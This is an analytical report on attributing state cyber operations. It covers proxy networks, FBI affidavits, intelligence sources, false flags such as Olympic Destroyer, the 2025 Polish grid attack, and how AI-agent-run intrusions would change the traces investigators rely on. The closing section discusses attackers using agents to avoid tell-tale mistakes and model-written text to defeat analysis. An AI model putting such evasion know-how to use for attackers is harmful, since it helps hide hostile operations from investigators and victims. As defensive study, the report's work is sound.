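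This identifies some of the tenants but doesn't attribute an intrusion to any of them. The agencies published a timeline of QTFY's activity from May 2018 to June 2026, including the theft of data from over 300 organisations in May 2024. They introduce it by saying that the group's "products and infrastructure" had targeted sensitive networks, which would be true whether QTFY's staff or a customer was using them. Lumen has the same difficulty. Most of the important targets that QScan probed later received connections from the covert network, but Lumen notes that customers may also have used the two products separately. The FBI told The Record that QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government, so an analyst can't assume that every user was part of the state.

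The group had also spent two years researching AI and adding it to its processes, though the FBI, NSA and CNMF don't describe what the hackers used it for.

#### The correction

The Justice Department's announcement of 26 August listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and several other federal bodies as victims. Two days later the department changed "victims" to "among the targets" and said the edits made the text match the sworn affidavit, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*. The Hacker News amended its article on 2 September.

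Investigators still say that attackers broke into Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Health and Human Services in September 2024. The attempt on the Senate in March 2026 failed. The correction concerns how far the attackers got, so it does not change the case against Nanjing Xinjiuwei. It is still a good reason to rely on the affidavit when an official announcement is more dramatic, because an agent swears to the affidavit before a court.

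### Two networks that criminals built

Russian military intelligence, the GRU, took over a network of Ubiquiti routers that criminals had already hacked. The criminals had got in with factory passwords that the owners had never changed, and had infected the routers with a program called Moobot. GRU hackers then used Moobot to install their own scripts and files, and turned the routers into a platform for spying. The Justice Department announced in February 2024 that a court-authorised operation had neutralised hundreds of these routers that January.

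Investigators who identified only the botnet's builder would have blamed a criminal gang for a state's espionage. Moobot was on every infected router, so its presence didn't help identify who was using the network to spy. The GRU's scripts were more useful, as was the stolen data its hackers kept on some of the routers. The FBI copied this material before deleting it, and the department attributed the activity to the GRU's Unit 26165, also known as APT28.

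A hijacked router can hold better evidence than the addresses of its neighbours in the network if the attacker uses it for more than forwarding traffic. Attackers are safer if they never store tools or stolen files on the router, and most users of a well-run network don't need to. The GRU was careless or in a hurry when it did so.

Police in Singapore arrested YunHe Wang, a Chinese citizen, on 24 May 2024 in the case of the residential proxy service 911 S5. US prosecutors allege that he had spread the proxy software since 2014 by hiding it in free VPN programs, and that he earned about $99 million from selling access. Three days before the arrest, US authorities had applied to seize the service's domains. The Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture* (2024) includes the notice they planned to display there, which names the FBI, the Pentagon's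 criminal investigators and the Commerce Department's export enforcement office.

According to the US Treasury, which sanctioned Wang that month, ordinary customer records linked him to 911 S5. He had run the business for years, and companies that supplied it with servers and other services had him on record as the subscriber.

His arrest identified the person who built the network but not its customers. The Justice Department estimated that fraudsters had used the network's addresses to file 560,000 false unemployment claims, costing over $5.9 billion, and the people who filed them were still unidentified. A customer list might have helped, but customers of such a service have good reason to give false names.

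### Finding one customer

The best public example of investigators identifying a tenant involves a different type of network, an ordinary commercial proxy service in the United States. Void Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that steals email on a large scale from targets of interest to the Russian government. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Criminal Complaint* (2026), an agent describes how the bureau traced the proxy company's customer accounts to a man called Denis Obrezko.

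The investigation began with two tips in June and July 2024, one from a foreign partner and one from a US company. Victims confirmed that the hackers had come in through accounts at the proxy company. The hackers chose an exit address near the victim, then presented a stolen session token, the string of characters that keeps a user logged in to an email account. They connected to the proxy company through a public VPN, so its record of their addresses did not help investigators find them.

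The FBI obtained court orders to record the connections of the suspected accounts. The records included the times, the amounts of data and the addresses and domain names at either end, but not what the hackers sent. Further proxy addresses in victims' logs led the FBI to other accounts that the group used. For five months, the FBI found little in the records besides attacks.

On 13 March 2025, while attacking at least two targets, the user of one account also opened Google, Reddit, a cryptocurrency site and three addresses that existed only on a private internal network. The agent thinks the hacker had probably forgotten that the proxy was still on. Opening the internal addresses left the name of the group's internal domain on the proxy company's equipment.

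From there the FBI followed two lines of evidence, one of which connected the internal domain to Void Blizzard. Records from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic, showed the IP address from which someone logged in to manage the domain on 24 April 2025. Someone used the same address seven times that day to log in to another account, which registered domains with misspelled versions of the names of Microsoft and the European Business Summit. On 5 May, another shared address linked that account to one that had registered a fake Microsoft domain, which Microsoft had publicly attributed to Void Blizzard. Unrelated VPN customers can share an address, but they are unlikely to log in on the same afternoon to register fake Microsoft domains.

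The other line of evidence was about money:

1. Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues security certificates for websites, had logged a rented server that made requests for the internal domain.
2. The company that rented out the server had received eight cryptocurrency payments for the account. The FBI traced one of them back to an earlier wallet.
3. That wallet had also paid two invoices from a seller of domain names. One was for the internal domain itself.
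4. Somebody had viewed the other invoice from three addresses. Two were anonymous, and the third belonged to an ordinary Russian internet provider.
5. The Russian address had logged in to one US online account about 1,283 times between September 2023 and February 2025.
6. The email address for that account shared a recovery phone number with a Google account in the name of Denis Obrezko. The same number was on a PayPal account in his full name, and a leaked Russian government database linked it to him too.

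The birth date in the leaked database was two days off the one on PayPal, which looks more like a typing error than a sign of a different man. The wallet is a greater weakness in the evidence, because both the server and the domain are linked to Obrezko through it. If the wallet belonged to someone who bought servers and domains for strangers, Obrezko might know nothing about the hacking. The FBI agent argues that such a reseller would have made many more than the wallet's ten transactions. This is a reasonable inference, though a small or new reseller might also have made only ten.

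The agent alleges in the affidavit that Obrezko obtained a server and a domain for the campaign, but does not claim that he was at the keyboard on 13 March or name a Russian agency. The FBI identified one person on the operator's side but not the organisation, and the evidence of a state role was mainly the choice of targets.

The identification required records from at least eight companies, most of them American and all willing or obliged to answer the FBI, and it might still have failed if one hacker had remembered to switch off a proxy. QTFY's customers left far fewer such records within the FBI's reach. They used a router supplied by a company in Nanjing and connected through Chinese telephone companies, and a US court can't compel any of these companies to hand over records. The FBI could see that government personnel in four places had logged in. To tell which of them broke into a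 particular laboratory, investigators would need the control panel's record of who was using which relays at the time, or a source inside QTFY or one of its clients.

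## What part has secret intelligence played?

Governments sometimes have a source inside an attacker's organisation, and several of the best-known attributions relied on one. The public usually learns this later, if at all, because a government that describes its source may lose it.

### Sony Pictures

In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole films, salary records and private emails from Sony Pictures Entertainment and disabled thousands of its computers. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible.

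In the Justice Department's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave three reasons for attributing the attack on Sony to North Korea and withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources and methods. The program that wiped Sony's computers shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with earlier North Korean software. IP addresses in known North Korean infrastructure had communicated with IP addresses written into the program. The tools also resembled those North Korea had used against South Korean banks and media outlets in March 2013. All three reasons compare the attack with activity the US government had already attributed to North Korea, so they could not persuade anyone who doubted those attributions.

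Many outside experts doubted them. FBI director James Comey answered with a newly declassified detail in a speech to a New York conference, *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat* (Comey, 2015). He said the hackers had nearly always sent their threats through proxy servers, but had several times connected directly, from addresses that only North Koreans used. He added that a team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and reached the same conclusion.

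The security researcher Marc Rogers was not convinced. Schneier (2015), in *Further Evidence Pointing to North Korea as Sony Hacker*, quotes his three objections:

- Careful hackers often set up their computers so that they can't connect without a proxy.
- The attackers could have relayed their messages through a machine in North Korea.
- Somebody else could have sent the threatening emails, since the messages Rogers had seen with incriminating content were on a public text-sharing site.

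The first objection is weak, because the Void Blizzard hacker made much the same mistake in 2025. The second raises the same problem as Karen's router, but relays are unusually hard to hijack in North Korea. The country has only 1,024 addresses of its own, and the few people allowed online there expect the state to watch them. The third objection exposed a real gap in the published evidence.

Less than two weeks after the speech, the *New York Times* reported where much of the government's confidence came from. According to CNN's summary, *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015), the National Security Agency had broken into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the internet. It had then planted software in networks used by North Korean hackers, including the unit that officials suspected of the Sony attack. This access helped officials link the attack to North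 Korea, but only after it had happened.

US prosecutors did not charge a person until 2018. That June, a court in Los Angeles received a complaint in which the FBI agent Nathan Shields laid out the evidence against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The Associated Press reported the charges in *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) when they became public in September. According to Shields's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), investigators used about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

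The hackers kept two sets of accounts. They used one for hacking, often under the alias "Kim Hyon Woo". The other belonged to Chosun Expo, a North Korean government front company that sold ordinary programming work from the Chinese city of Dalian. Park used his real name in the Chosun Expo accounts, and in 2011 his department head emailed a client a CV with Park's photograph, date of birth and university.

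The alias accounts and the Chosun Expo accounts were not completely separate. Some of the Chosun Expo accounts had the alias accounts in their address books, and both sets had access to the same encrypted archive. Investigators also followed four North Korean IP addresses, one of which the group used both for hacking and to reach the Chosun Expo accounts. In late March 2016 the activity on all four moved to new addresses, each higher than the old one by the same amount, which looks like one office renumbering its computers.

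Shields accuses Park of being one member of the conspiracy behind the attack, and several people shared the accounts. His evidence linking the company to the state comes partly from a witness who had dealt with the company and from a foreign investigative agency. Still, the complaint supports the FBI's 2014 conclusion with evidence that doesn't depend on the NSA's access. Intelligence may have helped the FBI decide which accounts to search first, but the complaint doesn't show whether it did.

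### The 2016 US election

In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant described an even more direct source. Its article *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* reported that the AIVD, one of the Netherlands' two intelligence services, got into the network of a university building beside Red Square in the summer of 2014. A Russian hacking group known as Cozy Bear worked there, usually about ten people at a time. The AIVD also took control of a security camera in the corridor and compared pictures of everyone who entered with pictures of known Russian spies. It concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group.

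From the Netherlands, the AIVD could watch Cozy Bear work. In November 2014 it warned the Americans that the group was attacking the State Department, and told them which servers the hackers were using to control their software. The Americans repeatedly cut off those servers over 24 hours while the hackers set up new connections. The following year the Dutch watched the group attack the Democratic Party. One American source told de Volkskrant that the NSA had broken into the phones of senior Russian intelligence officers in late 2015. The officers would search for news of an attack just before it happened, which suggested they knew about it in advance.

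Such access bypasses the chain of relays, and it can identify the operators, their organisation and the state at once. But the newspaper relied on six anonymous sources, and the AIVD declined to comment. The access also covered only one of the two Russian groups that broke into the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body. Satter and Corder's *Dutch Spies Caught Russian Hackers on Tape* reports the Associated Press's own finding that the other group, Fancy Bear, had targeted all but one of the two dozen or so officials whose emails were published before the election. The pictures from Moscow could therefore show who had spied on the party without showing who had published its emails.

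US prosecutors took up the second question in July 2018, when they charged twelve officers of Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The *Indictment* (Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, 2018) attributes the hacking and the staged release of documents to two GRU units, 26165 and 74455. Unit 26165 also used the Moobot routers.

The officers had used false names and paid in cryptocurrency, but the payments connected the parts of the operation. The Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers* explains that income from one bitcoin mining operation paid to register DCLeaks.com, a website that published stolen emails, and for servers and domains that the officers used to trick people into giving up their passwords. Account records provided another connection, because the officers had used the same email account to rent a server and to register for a link-shortening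 service. They used that service to disguise the link in the message that fooled the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign.

The most striking evidence was a set of searches. On 15 June 2016 somebody logged in to a Moscow server that Unit 74455 managed and looked up several English phrases, including "some hundred sheets". That evening the phrases appeared in the first blog post by "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a lone hacker. The prosecutors didn't explain how they learned of the searches or identified the unit that managed the server. They might have found the searches in a search company's records, but they probably identified the unit through intelligence. A detailed indictment can therefore conceal a source as effectively as a short press statement.

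### Contractors and their bank cards

In February 2024 an unknown person posted several hundred internal files of the Chinese contractor i-Soon on GitHub, including contracts, staff chat messages and product descriptions. Documents like these can show who ordered and paid for hacking, which traces in a victim's network rarely do.

In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against twelve Chinese nationals: eight i-Soon employees, two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, and two freelance hackers. All were still at large. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security.

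Sometimes a ministry ordered i-Soon's break-ins, and sometimes i-Soon hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards. An investigator who proves that i-Soon carried out an intrusion therefore knows only that the state might have bought the results, not whether it ordered the break-in. The freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, had some customers with no connection to the government.

An FBI affidavit about these two, which the Justice Department (2025) published, gives a good example of how payments can identify someone who uses relays. Yin allegedly broke into the US Treasury between September and December 2024 from rented servers. Investigators found that he had paid for the servers from the same source as two older hosting accounts, and they traced that source to an account in his own name. He had also opened the newest hosting account from the address last used to log in to one of the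 older ones, on the same day as that login.

Yin allegedly bought four domain names for a total of $21.44. He registered two of them through IP addresses in Germany and Spain, which the FBI agent believes belonged to victims' devices. This hid his own address but didn't help him much, because he had bought all four domains through one account, which he had opened from one of his rented servers. Zhou rented servers as "Charles Long" but paid for them with ten bank cards in his own name and one in his wife's. The agent says that sophisticated hackers commonly use aliases, but that financial transactions are harder to make anonymous.

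Governments published far less about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that broke into telephone companies in the United States and many other countries. On 27 August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries issued an advisory that linked the activity to three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. They said the companies supplied China's intelligence services, including units of the army and the Ministry of State Security. The advisory gives defenders long lists of techniques and indicators of compromise, but it includes no evidence for the link to the companies and doesn't match each company to particular intrusions.

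Thirteen countries signed the advisory, which is some reassurance because any of them could have refused. But their signatures don't amount to thirteen separate findings. If the link to the companies came from one American source that the others accepted, the advisory counts as only a single radar in Lin's comparison.

### What a government loses by explaining

In the Sony case, Comey said he wanted to show Americans as much as he could about why the FBI blamed North Korea, but to reveal as little as possible to the attackers about how it knew.

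In 2021 Florian Egloff and Max Smeets published a framework for deciding when a state should publicly attribute a cyber operation. It starts with the government's goal, which may be to establish what behaviour is acceptable, deter the attacker, force it to replace its tools, warn possible victims, build a common front with allies or raise the standing of its own agencies. It then considers the intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation and what the government can do afterwards. Depending on the goal and these conditions, the government may publish, complain to the attacker in private or tell nobody outside a small circle. Egloff and Smeets argue that more public attribution is not always better.

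Before disclosing what its intelligence shows, a government has to ask how certain it is and what it would lose. An attacker who learns that somebody is watching may change its methods or go quiet, and an ally may have been collecting intelligence from the same network. The government also has to ask whether a company or newspaper will publish first, and which of the attacker's tools disclosure would expose. Exposure does a lot of harm to an attacker who has spent millions on secret tools, but almost none to one who uses freely available tools. Disclosure can also bring new intelligence if the government keeps some of its access and watches the attacker try to work out how it was caught.

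Egloff and Smeets test the framework on a case in which publishing evidence put almost no secrets at risk. In April 2018, after a British tip, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian officers in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Russia already knew from the arrest that the Dutch had discovered the operation. That October the Dutch showed reporters the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow. The same day, the US Justice Department announced charges against the four men and three colleagues (*U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers*).

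The camera in Moscow was different, because it was useful only while the Russians didn't know about it. American officials told reporters that a "western ally" had helped against Cozy Bear, and some people in the Dutch services felt betrayed. According to de Volkskrant, both Dutch intelligence services became much more cautious about sharing intelligence. A government that publishes too much can lose access to its allies' sources as well as its own.

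*Release the Dutch Evidence of the Russian DNC Hack* (Bershidsky, 2018) argued that the Dutch had no reason to keep hiding the evidence once the newspaper had described it. This is a fair point about the existence of the access, which had ended by then anyway, but a weaker one about the files and pictures, which could still show the SVR how the Dutch got in and which officers they had recognised. Just Security, a US law and policy site, raised a similar concern about the Sony case, where hackers who heard Comey's speech had good reason to be less sloppy the next time.

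When the evidence behind an attribution is secret, outsiders can't check the claim or see whether officials ruled out a false flag. The University of Oxford's *Florian Egloff Publishes on the Public Attribution of Cyber Incidents* reports his view that public attributions often lack transparency and verifiability. He recommends international institutions that would strengthen trust in them. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* asks for less, calling for "reasonable transparency" about why one state blames another.

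How much an outsider should believe an accusation based on secret evidence depends on how likely the government would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader has weighed the published clues about the Sony hack and thinks there is a 50% chance that North Korea was responsible. The reader also thinks that the US government, after seeing its secret evidence, would blame North Korea 90% of the time if it were guilty and 5% of the time if it weren't. The accusation then multiplies the odds by 18, which raises the chance to about 95%. A more suspicious reader, who puts the second figure at 45% instead of 5%, should move only to about 67%.

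That opinion can improve with experience. The 2018 complaint let the public check the Sony attribution, which held up well. But the complaint came more than three years after President Obama blamed North Korea and his government imposed sanctions.

### If AI agents had done the work

If AI agents had carried out these operations, much of this evidence would still exist. Park would still have had an employer and a CV. i-Soon would still have needed contracts and customers, and someone would still have paid for Yin's servers and domains, even if an agent had placed the orders.

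Intelligence services can still learn from operators' offices and devices too. A camera in a corridor photographs whoever comes to work, whether they type commands themselves or instruct agents. A service that got into the office's network might learn even more than the Dutch did, because the operators would have to write instructions for their agents. Equipment seized from a car could contain the same instructions.

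Other evidence came from watching people do the work. The Sony hackers forgot to use their proxy, but the software that runs an agent can be set to block connections made without one. Unit 74455 looked up English phrases that a language model would have written for it. FBI analysts compared the Guardians of Peace's prose with earlier North Korean messages, which would have told them little if a model had written the prose. Park's group left links between its personal and hacking accounts over years of daily use. It would have fewer chances to do so if it used agents with new accounts for each operation, though a careless operator could still manage the agents from a personal computer.

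AI agents may also reduce the number of people involved. If two people can do the work of the ten in the Moscow office, an intelligence service has fewer people to photograph and fewer employees who might talk. But one unhappy employee can still leak a whole company's files.

A larger difficulty is that the intelligence services needed access before the attacks. The NSA had been in North Korean networks for about four years before the Sony attack, and the Dutch got into Cozy Bear's network a year before they saw it attack the Democrats, in what de Volkskrant calls something of a fluke. Agencies mostly make this effort against groups they already know. If AI agents allow a small criminal gang to do what once took an established military unit, the attacker will more often be someone nobody was watching. Investigators could not identify such a gang by bugging a ministry or reading leaked government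 contracts, so they would depend much more on its payments and devices.

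## How have attributions gone wrong?

Investigators have already mistaken a few unknown people for a hostile state. They have also faced forged evidence, borrowed tools and disagreements between competent analysts.

### Teenagers taken for Iraq

In February 1998 someone broke into unclassified US military computers, including systems at several air force bases and at Pearl Harbor. At the time, the United States was sending 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had closed several sites to weapons inspectors. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, found that some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of Iraq's few gateways to the internet (National Security Archive, 2023). The route, the timing and the military targets made officials ask whether Iraq was behind the attack. The deputy defence secretary called the break-ins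 the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen.

The route, timing and targets were all consistent with Iraq, but each was also plausible if someone else was responsible. The intruders' method was not evidence of a state either, since the flaw they used had been known for about a year.

Investigators solved the case with logs and a wiretap. Harvard University, whose computers the intruders had passed through, handed over its records on 13 February, and the owner of another machine involved agreed to stop it from trimming its logs. Freeh (1998), the FBI's director, reports in the memo *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* that agents then intercepted data under a court order and searched two homes in California on 25 February. Two teenagers confessed and told the agents about a third hacker, an Israeli teenager who had guided them. The FBI had first heard of the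 intrusions 22 days earlier. Nobody had publicly accused Iraq in that time, but the suspicion had reached the top of the Pentagon as it prepared for military operations there.

### Evidence planted to mislead

In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages on its website and social media accounts in the name of a "CyberCaliphate" that supported Islamic State. The name was plausible because jihadists had killed twelve people at the magazine Charlie Hebdo three months earlier. By June French investigators were following a lead to APT28, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. The security company FireEye had noticed that the CyberCaliphate's website was in the same block of addresses as some of APT28's servers. The disguise lasted about two months, though the French government did not formally blame the GRU until April 2025.

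A jihadist name is easy to invent, but the hackers who attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, went to more trouble. On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony, a program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors, the Wi-Fi and the Games' website, according to ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018). Analysts soon found that some of its code resembled that of Chinese groups and of Lazarus, the North Korean group that most researchers hold responsible for the Sony attack. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, warned that this mixture might be a false flag, evidence planted to make an operation look like someone else's. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* points out that shared code can also be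 innocent, because two unrelated groups may have taken it from the same source.

The strongest link to Lazarus was a Rich header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools write near the start of a Windows program. It lists the tools that built the program, their versions and how many items each one contributed. Programs with identical headers normally come from the same build environment. Kaspersky found that Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that destroys files, had the same header as a Lazarus program.

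Kaspersky's researchers then checked whether the header matched the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolkit came out, and it had start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers also built nearly identical code with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header. The only reasonable explanation was that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

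Another copy of the wiper, uploaded to a virus-scanning service from France on the day of the attack, had a genuine header. According to its timestamp, the attackers built it at 10:42, less than two hours after they struck hotels in Pyeongchang. This copy no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting computers down. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the forged header.

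Kaspersky had noticed the matching headers on 13 February but kept quiet because the clue "seemed too good to be true". It announced the forgery in early March, about four weeks after the attack. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* described the real attacker's identity as an open question, but noted that the attackers' choice of VPN and hosting provider resembled that of Sofacy, another name for APT28. Unnamed US officials had already told the *Washington Post* in late February that the GRU was responsible. The US Department of Justice announced the first public charges in October 2020, 32 months after the attack, in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The six belonged to Unit 74455, whereas APT28 is Unit 26165, so Kaspersky's tentative lead pointed to the GRU but to the wrong unit.

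### Hackers who use other hackers' access

A group can also mislead investigators by using another group's real tools. Turla, a Russian espionage group, is controlled by Centre 16 of the FSB, according to the European Union's *Cyber / Russia*. In 2017 Britain's NCSC warned that Turla was using two malicious programs, Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019 the NCSC and the NSA reported that the programs were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' infrastructure, taken their tools and data, and used their control servers to place its software on victims' machines.

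The agencies' evidence included Turla's scans of computers in at least 35 countries for an Iranian backdoor. The Iranians would not have needed to scan for it, because they knew where they had put it. In some cases a program arrived from an address associated with the Iranians, and Turla's servers connected to it later.

The NCSC was right that Turla was using the tools, but it wrongly treated them as Turla's own and did not publicly correct this for almost two years. During that time, an analyst who found Neuron on a victim's network might have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion. After the correction, an analyst could also have made the opposite mistake and blamed Iran for a Russian intrusion.

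In December 2024, Microsoft and Lumen reported that the hacking group Turla had spent two years using a Pakistani group's servers, mainly to reach Afghan government networks. By Lumen's count, this was the fourth known case since 2019 of Turla using another group's operations. Turla may have been trying to hide, save work or both. Investigators can correctly trace malicious software and server addresses to one group while another is directing the operation.

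### Two Russian services and one attack on Poland

A recent dispute concerns who attacked Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. The attackers struck about 30 renewable energy sites and a large heat and power plant, and tried to wipe an energy company's computers with a program called DynoWiper.

In January, ESET (2026), whose security software had blocked DynoWiper, blamed Sandworm, the usual name for the GRU's Unit 74455. The wiper skipped certain folders and treated large and small files differently, much like a program Sandworm had used against a Ukrainian financial institution a month earlier. In both cases the attackers spread the malware through Group Policy, a Windows feature administrators use to control all the computers in a network. Dragos, an industrial security company that was helping with the response, blamed Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm, in *Poland Power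 Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026).

*Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes how CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, started from the network traffic. The attackers came through hijacked rented servers and Cisco routers, and the team used commercial traffic records to find more devices with nearly identical characteristics. The devices' communication patterns largely matched those that Cisco and the FBI had published for infrastructure used by Static Tundra, a group linked to the FSB. The team also examined the malicious software, but DynoWiper was too unlike Sandworm's earlier programs to support an attribution. LazyWiper, another wiper used in the attack, had no distinctive features, and a language model had probably written most of it.

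The *DynoWiper update* then limited ESET's claim to the wiping. ESET had not seen how the attackers first got in, and it suggested that another group might have broken in for them. It had confirmed a case of this in Ukraine in 2025, where a group called UAC-0099 broke into targets and passed the access to Sandworm.

In July, Britain and the EU blamed the FSB. Neither the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* nor the EU's statement explains how officials ruled out the GRU.

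| Date in 2026 | Who made the judgement | Group or service blamed | Stated confidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | ESET | Sandworm (GRU) | Medium | The whole attack |
| January | Dragos | Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm | Moderate | The whole attack |
| 30 January | CERT Polska | Static Tundra (linked to the FSB) | None given | The infrastructure; Sandworm's role left open |
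| 30 January | ESET | Sandworm (GRU) | Medium | Only the wiping |
| 13 July | UK government and European Union | FSB Centre 16 | None given | The attack |

A handover would reconcile the two sides, but it fits CERT Polska's findings badly. The team found that the attackers used infrastructure overlapping with Static Tundra's throughout the operation, including to deploy the wipers. If Sandworm did the wiping, it probably used the FSB group's relays as well as its access. This is possible, since groups share covert networks, but it would require close cooperation between two services.

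ESET also argued that it knew of no other group that had recently used wipers against targets in the EU. This is weak evidence, because by that test any group's first destructive attack in Europe would look like Sandworm's. CERT Polska acknowledged that nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by Static Tundra before. On the published evidence, the FSB is the better-supported attribution, because the traffic connects a specific group's infrastructure to several stages of the attack, whereas the software similarities are fairly general. The governments may also have had intelligence that settled the question.

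The disagreement continues. In June, *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, an article on a Polish news site, reported that ESET still attributed the use of DynoWiper to Sandworm with moderate confidence. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, lists both attributions.

All these judgements agree on the responsible state, so the dispute matters little for deciding which government to blame. It matters more to a prosecutor who wants to charge individual officers or a company trying to predict what the same hackers will do next. In June President Putin called European accusations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

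### China's counter-claims

Besides denying any connection to Volt Typhoon, the group linked to the KV botnet, China has accused the United States of inventing one. In April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published the first of three reports on the group. The report argued that US intelligence agencies and security companies were trying to win bigger budgets and contracts.

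The center's main technical evidence was that some addresses linked to Volt Typhoon also appeared in a security company's report on Dark Power, a criminal group that encrypts victims' files for ransom. The center concluded that Volt Typhoon's hackers were ordinary criminals. But the two groups may only have used the same covert network.

The third report, in October 2024, pointed to Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks had exposed in 2017. Marble can disguise malicious software and contains sample text in Chinese, Russian and other languages. Its existence is a fair reason to distrust foreign words in a program's code and shows that the United States has considered how to mislead investigators, but it is not evidence that the CIA did so here. It also does little to weaken the case against Volt Typhoon, because the group mostly avoids malicious software and uses the administrative tools already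 on its victims' computers.

The United States and its allies stood by their attribution. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan during a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning. China still publicly denies involvement.

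The counter-claims are weak, but they are harder to dismiss because the US government has published so little evidence of China's role. Readers who distrust both governments have to choose between a poor argument and a claim they mostly can't check.

### Errors that nobody counts

Databases such as the European Repository of Cyber Incidents collect publicly reported attacks and record who, if anyone, was blamed for each. Researchers can use these databases to study how often victims or governments name an attacker and how long that takes. But the databases include an attack only if someone noticed it, recognised it as an attack and made it public.

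An attack on a second Polish heat and power plant would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error if it had been the only one that day. On the same morning as the other attacks, a steam turbine shut down at the plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were working there, and the company assumed they had made a mistake. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the team treated the failure as a possible attack only because it knew of the others. The investigation took more than three months. The attackers had damaged the controller they came in through beyond recovery, and plant staff had erased other logs by resetting equipment to get it working again. The team reconstructed the attackers' route largely from a mobile phone company's records and the memory of a router at a wind farm.

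Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents involving critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that it believes about 75% were linked to hostile states. That is roughly 150 or more incidents, far more than Britain publicly attributes in a year. The figure doesn't show how confident the agency was in each case or how often it later changed its mind.

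No count of false flags can include the ones that worked, because when investigators are fooled, their conclusion looks the same as a correct one. Six exposed false flags would mean that another six went unnoticed if analysts catch half of all attempts, or another 54 if they catch one in ten. The number of exposed cases alone can't show which rate is right.

### Cheap and expensive disguises

The known cases still give some idea of what attackers find worth doing. Simple disguises are common, and most imitate criminals or activists rather than another state. Attackers needed a name and some slogans to pose as the CyberCaliphate, and a blog to pose as Guccifer 2.0, the supposed lone hacker of 2016. ESET reports that Sandworm disguised destructive attacks on Polish and Ukrainian logistics companies as ransomware in 2022. In a Ukrainian case in 2024, Sandworm's wiper displayed an apparent ransom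 note with a nonexistent Bitcoin address. Such disguises may cause confusion for a few days and let a government deny responsibility, but careful examination usually exposes them.

Detailed imitation of a particular foreign group is much rarer in the public record, and Olympic Destroyer is the best-documented case. The forger had to know which obscure features analysts compare, and could not test the forgery on them. The forgery also had to be in every copy of the program, including one built in a rush. Even a perfect forged header would have disguised only the software. According to the US Department of Justice, the Russian officers' group had been sending deceptive emails to Olympic athletes and officials since December 2017, so a convincing North Korean disguise would have had to cover those emails from the first one, along with the accounts and servers behind them. Even then, the choice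 of target would have given analysts a reason to suspect Russia, which had a grievance after the Games' organisers banned its athletes from competing under their own flag.

Turla avoided most of this work by using another group's real tools and servers, but it first had to break into a foreign intelligence operation and stay there unnoticed. AI may make it easier to imitate another group's code, but it does not by itself provide that group's servers or a history of using them.

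## What traces does an AI-run intrusion leave?

Many of the clues investigators used to solve past cases, such as working hours, misspellings, the language of notes and favourite tools, came from people doing the work by hand. When AI agents do the work, some of these clues disappear and others appear in different places. Agents also keep their own records, and investigators learned most of what they know about several 2026 cases from those records.

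### Working hours and typing errors

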